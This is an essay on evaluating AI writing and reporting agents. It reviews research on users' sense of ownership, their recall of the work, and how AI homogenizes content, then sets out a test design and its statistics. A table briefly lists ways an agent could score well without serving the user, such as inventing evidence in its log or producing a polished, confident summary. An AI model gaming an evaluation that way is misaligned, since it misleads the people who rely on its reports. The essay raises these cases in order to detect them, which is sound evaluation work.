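The analyst can approve a report and have her name on the cover, yet still feel that it isn't hers. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, made one by changing up to 30 words in an AI draft, chose one from three AI drafts, and accepted one AI draft unchanged. They then rated who each text should belong to, from −50 ("me") to +50 ("AI").

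Participants rated all three kinds of AI postcard significantly closer to the AI's end of the ownership scale than the postcard they wrote themselves. Editing or choosing a draft made no significant difference to ownership, though 30 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. For half the participants, the model was trained on samples of their own writing, which also had no detectable effect. Yet when participants posted the cards online and filled in the author's name, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for each kind of AI postcard.

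In a second study, 96 people each received a finished postcard from the AI, and a menu that included the AI replaced the blank author field. Of these, 71 (74%) named the AI, compared with 23% for finished postcards in the first study. The participants were different, but the increase suggests that declared authorship depends heavily on the form people fill in. The correlation between feeling that the text belonged to the AI and naming the AI was only 0.24. The analyst will probably sign the report because that is her job, so a tester has to ask about ownership directly.

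### Better essays with less ownership

Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, measured ownership alongside quality and satisfaction. Each of 131 people wrote three argumentative essays of at least 250 words. They wrote one alone, one with suggestions for the next sentence, and one with suggestions for the next paragraph, all from GPT-3. These are the differences from writing alone:

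| | Quality (1 to 7) | Satisfaction (1 to 20) | Ownership (1 to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence suggestions | −0.29 | −2.14 | −3.66 |
| Paragraph suggestions | +0.18 | −1.89 | −5.65 |

Paragraph suggestions led to the best essays but the weakest sense of ownership. The gain in quality was largest for people who don't write regularly, and professional writers had no significant gain. Writers were most satisfied with the essays they wrote alone. A tester who measures only quality, ownership or satisfaction therefore can't work out the other two.

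The questions about satisfaction and ownership both began by telling people they had collaborated with an AI. This wording doesn't fit an essay written alone, and in the other conditions it may have lowered ownership by reminding people of the AI's help. A neutral question such as "How much does this report feel like your own work?" would avoid the problem.

### Longer requests

Joshi and Vogel (2024) used a fuller scale in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*. People rated personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the four ratings. The ratings agreed so closely (a reliability of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum) that one or two of the questions would probably be enough when time is short.

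In the first experiment, 31 people produced stories of 150 to 200 words, either alone or by writing a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ownership rose with the length of the prompt:

| What the person wrote | Ownership |
|---|---|
| A prompt of three words | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 |
| The whole story | 6.29 |

Longer prompts contained more of the plot, and the resulting stories were more like the prompts. But in a second experiment with 34 other people, prompts of up to 250 words did not increase ownership further. Ownership stayed between 4.5 and 4.7, compared with 6.19 for a story written alone, even though some people had typed more words than the finished story contained.

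Few users will write that much voluntarily, so Joshi and Vogel tried a submit button that people had to hold down for up to 20 seconds if their prompt was short. Average prompt length rose from 35 words to 77. They didn't measure ownership in that experiment, but *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that such techniques can also increase it.

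A request that states more of the user's decisions leaves the agent less to guess, so it should help the result match her intent and feel more like hers. But a result can have one of these qualities without the other. The analyst might write a long, careful request and feel strongly attached to a report on the wrong quarter, or write one line and get exactly the right report without feeling that she had made it. Low ownership isn't necessarily a failure. Joshi and Vogel cite an experiment in which people gave up part of their pay to keep an AI's help, although they felt less ownership when it was the main writer.

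### Remembering what the report contains

Low ownership matters more if the user also can't remember or explain the work. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with neither. According to The Decoder, most were students, and they wrote in three sessions over four months, with 20 minutes for each essay. *PAUSE* (2026), which describes a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, reports in its summary of the study that the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and recalled them less well, and that some effects lingered when they later wrote unaided.

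*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that the claim about lingering effects rests on a final session with only 18 participants. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that the study should be interpreted more conservatively, and that seems right. The 54 participants were split into three groups, an average of 18 per group, and students may have had little reason to care about timed essays on set topics. Brain activity would probably also differ when a tool does part of the work, even if the tool did no lasting harm.

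The finding about recall is the most relevant to the sales report. If the analyst can't say which months her report covers without opening it, she can hardly have checked that the agent chose the right ones. A tester can ask her to explain the main figures from memory, which takes two minutes and doesn't depend on how she feels about the report. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on software development with AI, notes that no study has traced which practices prevent this kind of loss of recall outside the classroom.

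### How researchers measure sameness

Shifts in what individual users want can add up across a group. If the agent nudges every analyst towards the same structure and the same points, their reports will become more alike. The usual way to detect this is to compare texts by different people on the same topic. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, score each text d by its average similarity to the others:

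H(d) = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ sim(d, d′)

n is the number of texts on the topic, and the sum runs over every other text d′. The group's score is the average of H over all the texts. The function sim can count shared words, use a language model to compare meanings, or compare the two texts' main points.

Suppose three analysts in different divisions ask the same agent for a commentary on three things the board should know. Before the run, each privately writes down the points she has in mind.

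| Analyst | Points she had in mind | Points in the finished report |
|---|---|---|
| A | returns, new customers, prices | returns, new customers, prices |
| B | returns, late deliveries, staffing | returns, new customers, late deliveries |
| C | new customers, late deliveries, a rival's launch | returns, new customers, a rival's launch |

Let the similarity of two lists be the number of points they share divided by the number of different points they contain together. Before the run, any two analysts share one point out of five:

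average similarity = (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5) / 3 = 0.2

In the finished reports, any two share two points out of four:

average similarity = (2/4 + 2/4 + 2/4) / 3 = 0.5

All three analysts might be satisfied, because each report contains at least two of the points its analyst had in mind. B may also be glad that the agent thought of new customers. Nothing in any one report looks wrong, but the reports are much more alike than the analysts' own ideas were, and the board no longer hears about staffing.

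### Convergence through text and through ideas

Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers and collected 300 essays on ten topics. A third were written without AI help, a third with suggestions from the original GPT-3, and a third with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version trained further on human feedback. The average similarity between the essays' main points, measured by shared wording, was 0.154 without AI, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT.

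Only the increase in similarity with InstructGPT was statistically significant. It was about 8%, too small for a reader comparing two essays to notice. Across the whole collection, the share of distinct main points fell from 94% without AI to 88% with InstructGPT, at one of the thresholds the researchers used for treating two points as the same. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. The convergence came from the model's text, which made up about a third of each essay.

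People's own sentences can also become more alike if the AI supplies the idea. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, some up to five, and the rest had no AI. All of them wrote the story themselves. Readers rated the stories of people who could request five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those of people without AI. Usefulness here meant suitability for the audience and for publication. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained the most.

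Stories by people with access to AI ideas were also less varied, as measured by how similar they were to the average story in their group. Similarity rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and 0.72 with up to five, or roughly a tenth of the full range among unaided stories. Because the measure compares each story with the group's average instead of with every other story, the numbers aren't comparable with those of Padmakumar and He. Readers preferred the AI-assisted stories, but writers rated their own stories no differently whether they had access to AI or not.

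Researchers have found the same pattern outside fiction. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which AI feedback improved individual play, but players converged on similar opening moves. Closer to agents, *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports that vibe coding, where people describe the software they want and an AI writes it, increases individual creativity but reduces collective diversity.

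### Convergence towards one group's habits

A rise in the average similarity between two groups' writing doesn't show which group changed. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then to write an email asking for leave. Some received short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it.

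To find which country's writing moved more towards the other's, the researchers compared people who wrote with AI to people from the other country who wrote without it. AI moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing more than it moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing (effect sizes of 0.22 and 0.12, both small). A program trained to tell the two countries' texts apart correctly identified 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails alone, which had no dishes or festivals to reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

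Descriptions of Diwali written without AI, for example, mentioned the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while those written with it tended towards sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The assistant always suggested Christmas first, but few people seem to have switched festivals because of this. Without AI, 3 of 24 Indians chose Christmas, compared with 5 of 36 with it. The study can't show what the second group would have chosen alone, because nobody asked them beforehand.

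With AI, the Indian participants used a more varied vocabulary within each text, which brought them level with the Americans, even though the texts as a group became more alike. Measuring each text separately would have missed this convergence, or even suggested the opposite. For an agent used in several countries or professions, testers should therefore report similarity within and between groups of users, and check whose habits the results are moving towards.

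### When results stay varied

Using the same model doesn't always make people's work more alike. The original GPT-3 contributed slightly more of each essay than InstructGPT did, but it didn't make essays significantly more alike because its suggestions were more varied. Most products use models with further training, so this exception gives users little reassurance, but it suggests that developers could preserve variety by changing how a model behaves. The effect also depends on the topic. InstructGPT essays had the highest typical similarity on only seven of Padmakumar and He's ten topics.

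*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review that pools earlier experiments, concludes that people working with AI produce more similar results "in some settings". *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving the AI a variety of characters can reduce this similarity. Offering more ideas may not be enough, since Doshi and Hauser found nearly the same similarity with five ideas available as with one.

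Information about the user may help too. In a preliminary check, Agarwal and colleagues saw GPT-4o switch to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context. An agent that reads the analyst's old reports has far more context, and it might reproduce her habits instead of its own. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) examines how design choices affect variety and notes that earlier studies tested only a few fixed combinations of agents, tasks and users.

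Sameness is sometimes desirable. Three reports on the same quarter should give the same total, and a company may insist on one layout. Sameness is a concern only for choices that the facts and the company's rules leave open, such as which three points the board should hear about.

### From short texts to long runs

Most of these experiments used texts of under 400 words and models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all long out of date. The writers saw each suggestion as it arrived and could reject it. An analyst who receives a report from a 200-step agent run sees only the outcome of most choices and may never learn the alternatives. That gives her less chance to resist the agent's preferences, but she also isn't writing sentences that might persuade her. Nobody seems to have measured how far a finished draft from a long run shifts what its user says she wanted.

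Because an agent does a larger share of the work, it could also make results more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which each human essay added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as an essay by GPT-4. The model wrote its essays entirely, so these studies are closer to handing over a whole task than the experiments with suggestions are. But it could not read a user's files or ask a user questions. No one has tested whether an agent's questions and research make its results more individual, or whether its many small default choices make them less so.

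The finding that applies most safely to long agent runs is that ownership needs its own question, alongside those about satisfaction and quality. It is also reasonable to assume that people's memories of what they wanted are unreliable after they have seen a result. The effect sizes should not be applied to agent runs.

### Recording the intent before the run

A tester needs a record of the user's original view to tell whether it has changed. The analyst should write this record before she sees a draft, a plan or even a clarifying question, because any of these may change what she wants. For each choice the report involves, she notes what she prefers and how much it matters, or that she has no view. The tester hides the record from the agent because it contains the answers to questions the agent should ask.

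Suppose she states preferences on ten choices, and the finished report matches seven of them. After reading it, she states her preferences again without seeing her first answers, and now the report matches nine:

match with the intent before the run = 7 / 10 = 70%

match with the intent after the run = 9 / 10 = 90%

The tester should report both figures, because asking her only at the end would have given 90% and hidden that she had changed her mind on two choices. The tester then shows her the first record and asks why she changed her mind. If she explains that the draft revealed a sharp fall in sales of one product, she has learned something, and the change is probably an improvement. If she insists that she had always wanted the report organised by product, the first record contradicts her.

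Her explanation may itself be a rationalisation, so a larger test should assign drafts at random, much as Jakesch and colleagues assigned opinions. Suppose 20 analysts receive a report organised by product and 20 receive one organised by customer, with the same correct figures. In each group, 16 say that their report has the structure they wanted. Then 80% of the first group say they wanted products, compared with at most 20% of the second. Because assignment was random, the draft accounts for this difference of about 60 percentage points, apart from sampling error. The 80% approval is therefore weak evidence of what these analysts wanted beforehand.

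Writing down an intent can also affect the test, because people may stick to what they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues avoided it for this reason. A tester can ask a random half of the users to write down their intent, then compare how often each half accepts its results. As with ratings repeated after use, a few users should also answer twice with no draft in between.

### Comparing results across users

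The second addition to the test is to collect the reports produced for at least twenty or so users who make similar, open-ended requests. The tester lists the choices in each report, leaves out those determined by the facts or the company's rules, and calculates the average similarity between the lists. Comparing these lists is better than comparing the prose, because a shared house style makes texts look alike even when their points differ.

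A similarity score means little without a baseline, because some users may have wanted the same thing, and an agent that gives it to them has done its job. The records from before the run provide that baseline. If the analysts' preferences had an average similarity of 0.2 and their reports have 0.5, as in the small example, the agent has probably increased the similarity. Reports that people write without an agent are a useful second baseline, because analysts also change their plans when they work alone. The tester should also count how many different points appear across all the reports, and read the ones that have disappeared.

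Twenty reports make 190 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent evidence, because one unusual report affects 19 of them. Agarwal and colleagues drew 1,104 similarity scores from 24 Indian writers and tested them as though each score were independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A safer method is to shuffle people, rather than pairs, between the group with the agent and the group without it, recalculate the difference each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the real one.

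If different analysts' reports are too similar, running one analyst's request ten times will help find the cause. Ten nearly identical reports would suggest that the agent has a strong default. If the ten reports differ, the analysts may be leaving the same things unsaid, or choosing the same kind of draft when the agent offers several.

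## Combining the measures in one test

Suppose the analyst's company has to choose between two agents, A and B. People in several departments supply 155 tasks from work they are about to do, including her quarterly sales report. With one change, the same plan can compare two check-in policies for a single agent.

The tester first writes down what would settle the choice. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the former International Network of AI Safety Institutes, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance and measure its components separately. Agent tests are formally outside its scope, but the advice still applies. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) suggests three components: whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the rules, and whether it made the right decision about committing to an action.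 For the sales report, the tester checks whether the figures are right, whether the agent left the database alone, and whether it was right to email the board when it did.

The tester should name the main result beforehand, because with four or five to choose from, one will often favour the tester's preferred agent by chance. A sensible choice is the share of runs that miss no vetoed item, since the tester decides on those items before anyone sees a report.

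### The steps in order

1. Each user writes her request as she normally would, then privately records everything she wants. If she made the record first, her request would probably be more complete than usual.
2. The tester turns the record into a checklist, marks the vetoes, tries the list on a few practice results and freezes it.
3. Each agent does every task twice, once with a way to ask the user questions and once without. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the files and databases. For a sample of tasks, each agent also gets the complete request, which shows whether it can do the work at all.
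4. In a random half of the tasks, the same half for both agents, the user changes the request once. The change comes after the agent has done work that it affects, such as dropping a region once there is a company total. A second frozen checklist covers the changed request.
5. Graders who don't know which agent did the work mark it against the checklist. Code checks whatever a program can compute.
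6. The user sees her request, the result and independent evidence about it, and decides whether she would use it as it stands. She gives her main reason.
7. The tester logs the minutes she spends answering, reviewing and repairing, and separately how long the agent waits for her.
8. After she has used the work, the tester asks again whether she would accept it.

The user judges only the runs in which the agent could ask questions, because those are closest to what she would get in practice. The other runs need only checklist grades, so she reads two reports per task instead of four.

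She still goes through the task twice, and A's question about fiscal quarters may remind her to mention them to B. A coin toss should therefore decide which agent goes first, with a few days between the two runs. The second agent gets the original request word for word, and if it asks the same question, she gives the same answer. She can take only one report to the board, so if both are acceptable, another coin toss should decide which one. Otherwise the follow-up would mostly cover the reports she preferred.

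To compare check-in policies, the tester can pair two similar tasks, such as sales reports for two divisions, and randomly assign a policy to each. Running the same task under both policies wouldn't work, because an analyst who had reviewed a draft at step 60 would still remember it when she tried a policy with no review until the end. Results will differ more often between two different reports than between two runs of the same one, so this comparison needs more pairs. A conversation should keep its assigned version if the user returns to it later, as in the ratings study by Chen and colleagues.

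If an LLM judge does some of the grading, it should come from a different company than either agent. Bodhwani and colleagues found that, compared with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.75 points out of 7 more generous to Claude agents than to other agents. Averaging four judges' scores didn't help with closely matched pairs of agents, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong.

People should grade a sample too, and the tester should keep each person's marks. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree, comparing a judge with their pooled label often makes the judge appear to match or surpass them. The tester should therefore report the judge's agreement with people separately for items the people agreed on and items they didn't.

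### What each measure detects

| Measure | Detects | Misses | Cost | How an agent could score well without serving the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User judgment | Requirements nobody wrote down, and correct work that she can't use | Errors she can't see, and wishes that the draft itself changed | Her time for every result, and again after use | A pleasant conversation, a polished report and a confident summary |
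| Checklist | Particular missed requirements, and broken limits during the run | Anything absent from the list | Hours of preparation per task, then little per run | Long output that touches every item, or invented evidence in the log |
| Question behaviour | Whether the agent noticed a gap, and whether it asked in time | Whether it used the answer, and whether it guessed | A list of known gaps, and someone to answer | Asking about everything, or only about obvious gaps |

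The share of gaps that an agent closes by asking questions is easier to grade than the share of its questions that were unnecessary. Ning and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 95.2% of the details that an agent had to ask about. The researchers couldn't compare the judge with people item by item on unnecessary requests, because two graders may divide one message into different numbers of requests. A small difference in Ask-F1 may therefore come from how the grader counts requests.

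Automation can also distort the choice of measures, because, as NAAIMES warns, it favours whatever a machine can score easily. In this test, code can check the currency of every figure in seconds, but only the analyst can judge whether the commentary would help the board. The currency checks shouldn't outweigh her judgement just because there are more of them.

### When the measures disagree

If the analyst rejects a report that passes the checklist, the tester should look for her reason in her private record. If it is there, the checklist is missing an item, and the tester has to add it and regrade both agents. If it isn't, she may have taken the requirement for granted, or thought of it while reading the report. The first explanation is more likely if a colleague independently rejects the report for the same reason. The tester should also check that the grader was right to pass the items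 related to her complaint, and use the baseline adjustment to check that she doesn't reject reports written by people just as often.

Sometimes the analyst accepts a report that failed the checklist. The failed item may be unfair. OpenAI describes this problem in coding benchmarks, where the original problems came from long exchanges between people, so the description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match. A checklist based on an hour's conversation with the analyst can likewise include something the agent couldn't look up or ask about. If the item is fair, the tester shows her the evidence for it and asks again. She may have overlooked a serious mistake, or she may not care about the item, and then it should have less weight in the next version. If the item has a veto, the run still fails.

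When the agent asks good questions but produces a poor result, the tester should follow one answer through the run. Suppose the analyst said "May to July" at step 12. The queries may still use April to June, the summary at step 100 may omit her answer, or the agent may have computed the total before asking. If the agent used all her answers correctly, the tester should next check its run with the complete request. If it failed there too, it probably can't do the task, and better questions wouldn't help.

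An agent that gets a good result without asking questions may have given the analyst the best outcome or made a lucky guess. The log shows whether the agent found the fiscal calendar in an old board report before it chose the dates. If it did, it saved her an interruption, although this doesn't raise its Ask-F1 score. If it didn't, the tester can check for guessing by rerunning the task with a different fiscal calendar in the files.

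### How many tasks the test needs

Both agents do the same tasks, so the tester can compare them task by task. Tasks that both agents pass or both fail don't help show which agent is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. McNemar's test therefore compares the number of tasks that only A passed with the number that only B passed.

The number of tasks depends on d, the share of tasks on which the agents' results differ, and δ, the smallest difference in success rates worth detecting:

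n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²)]² / δ²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when the agents are equally good (the significance level). The 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ if there is one (the power). Medical researchers use this formula too, for example in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. If the results differ on 20% of tasks and the company wants to detect a 10-point difference, then

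n = [1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √0.19]² / 0.01 ≈ 155 tasks

A typical result, if A really is ten points better, would look like this:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 90 | 23 |
| A fails | 8 | 34 |

A succeeds on 113 tasks and B on 98, a difference of 9.7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 3 to 17 points, so even a test of this size leaves a lot of doubt about how much better A is.

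Without pairing, success rates of about 73% and 63% would require around 340 tasks for each agent. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar reduction on a public leaderboard, where pairing lowered the required number by a factor of 2.15 in the median comparison. Kotawala also warns that several popular calculators assume separate groups. Multiplying their answer by one minus the correlation between the two agents' results can give about half the number needed, even though it looks like a reasonable correction for pairing.

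The 20% is a guess until the test begins. If the true figure is 30%, the company will need 234 tasks. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes a solution from medical trials. Partway through, researchers count the pairs with different results, without revealing which treatment is ahead, and then adjust the sample size.

The tester should also choose the version of the test in advance. If 31 tasks have different results and split 21 to 10, the standard version gives p = 0.048 and the exact version gives p = 0.071, which are on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact version needs more pairs to reach the same power than the standard version or a compromise called mid-p.

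A small company may have only 40 suitable tasks. If two agents get different results on 20% of them, or about eight tasks, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more, which means one agent would have to do better on nearly all eight. A test this small can still uncover serious failures, but it usually can't show which of two good agents is better.

### Ten runs of one task

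Ten runs of the sales report repeat a single task. Every run has the same two databases and the same unstated fiscal calendar, so an agent that tends to assume calendar quarters will fail most of them for the same reason. The runs provide good evidence of how the agent handles this report, but little evidence of how it would handle a different one.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two sources of uncertainty in an average score:

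variance = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT)

Here n is the number of tasks, T is the number of runs per task, σ_b² is how much tasks differ in difficulty, and σ_w² is how much runs of the same task differ. Extra runs per task reduce only the second term. Suppose the company can do 400 runs in total, and σ_b² is five times σ_w². Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks forty times each.

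Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against calculating a standard error as though every answer came from a separate question. Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake in their formula for a confidence interval, which divides by the total number of runs, although they later advise using an average for each task. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) correctly treats three runs of each of 60 tests as 60 units, not 180. In the company's test, five runs of each task would produce 775 results per agent. Counting these as 775 separate tasks could make the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

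Repeated runs would be enough if the company cared only about these 155 tasks. But it presumably wants an agent for next year's work, so the interval must also reflect the choice of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, draws this distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider range of similar questions.

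Tasks can also overlap. If 31 analysts each supply five tasks, each set of five reflects one person's habits and perhaps draws on the same files. If the difference between the agents has a correlation of 0.1 across one analyst's tasks, the required number of tasks rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, from 155 to 217. When calculating the interval, the tester should resample analysts, keeping each one's tasks together, instead of resampling single tasks, much as *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) resamples whole families of related tasks.

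Repeated runs are still useful. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, and each agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. The models are now old, but the difference between solving a task sometimes and solving it every time would still matter to an analyst who gets one attempt. Setting the model's sampling randomness to zero didn't remove the variation, and it lowered another agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

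Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times, and its researchers use five runs. They point out that two agents with the same success rate can fail differently. One may always fail on the same tasks, which the analyst can learn to do herself, while the other fails unpredictably.

With repeated runs, the tester averages each agent's results on each task, subtracts one agent's average from the other's, and analyses the 155 differences. McNemar's test no longer applies, because the averages aren't simply pass or fail. The tester can grade every run with the checklist, but the user should judge only one randomly chosen run per agent on each task, since few people would carefully read ten versions of the same report.

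### Success beside the user's minutes

Suppose agent A succeeds on 73% of tasks and takes 24 minutes of the user's time per task, while agent B succeeds on 63% and takes 14. A blended score that subtracts one point per minute gives both agents 49. At half a point per minute, A leads 61 to 56, and at two points, B leads 35 to 25. The ranking depends on the penalty the tester chooses, so the report should give success and minutes separately, each with its interval.

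The company can then see that A needs 1,000 more minutes per 100 tasks but produces ten more successes, which is 100 extra minutes for each extra success. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on whether someone will check the work. The Princeton researchers note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person but not to work alone.

The minutes need enough data too. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses a rule of thumb for two separate groups:

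runs per group = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

If the user's time has a standard deviation of 15 minutes, detecting a five-minute difference takes 16 × 225 / 25 = 144 runs per agent. The 155 tasks would be enough, and pairing should reduce the number needed. Averages can hide a few very long repairs, so the tester should also report how many tasks took more than an hour.

A full test is too expensive to repeat for every update. Bodhwani and colleagues suggest using a cheap judge for routine comparisons and repeating the full test when the judge, the simulated user or the range of agents changes, or when two agents are close. They also had the judge decline to choose when the gap between two agents' scores was within sampling error. The judge's error rate on close pairs fell from 31% to 14.8% among those it still ranked. When the judge declines, the company can run the full test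 or choose the agent that takes less of the analyst's time.
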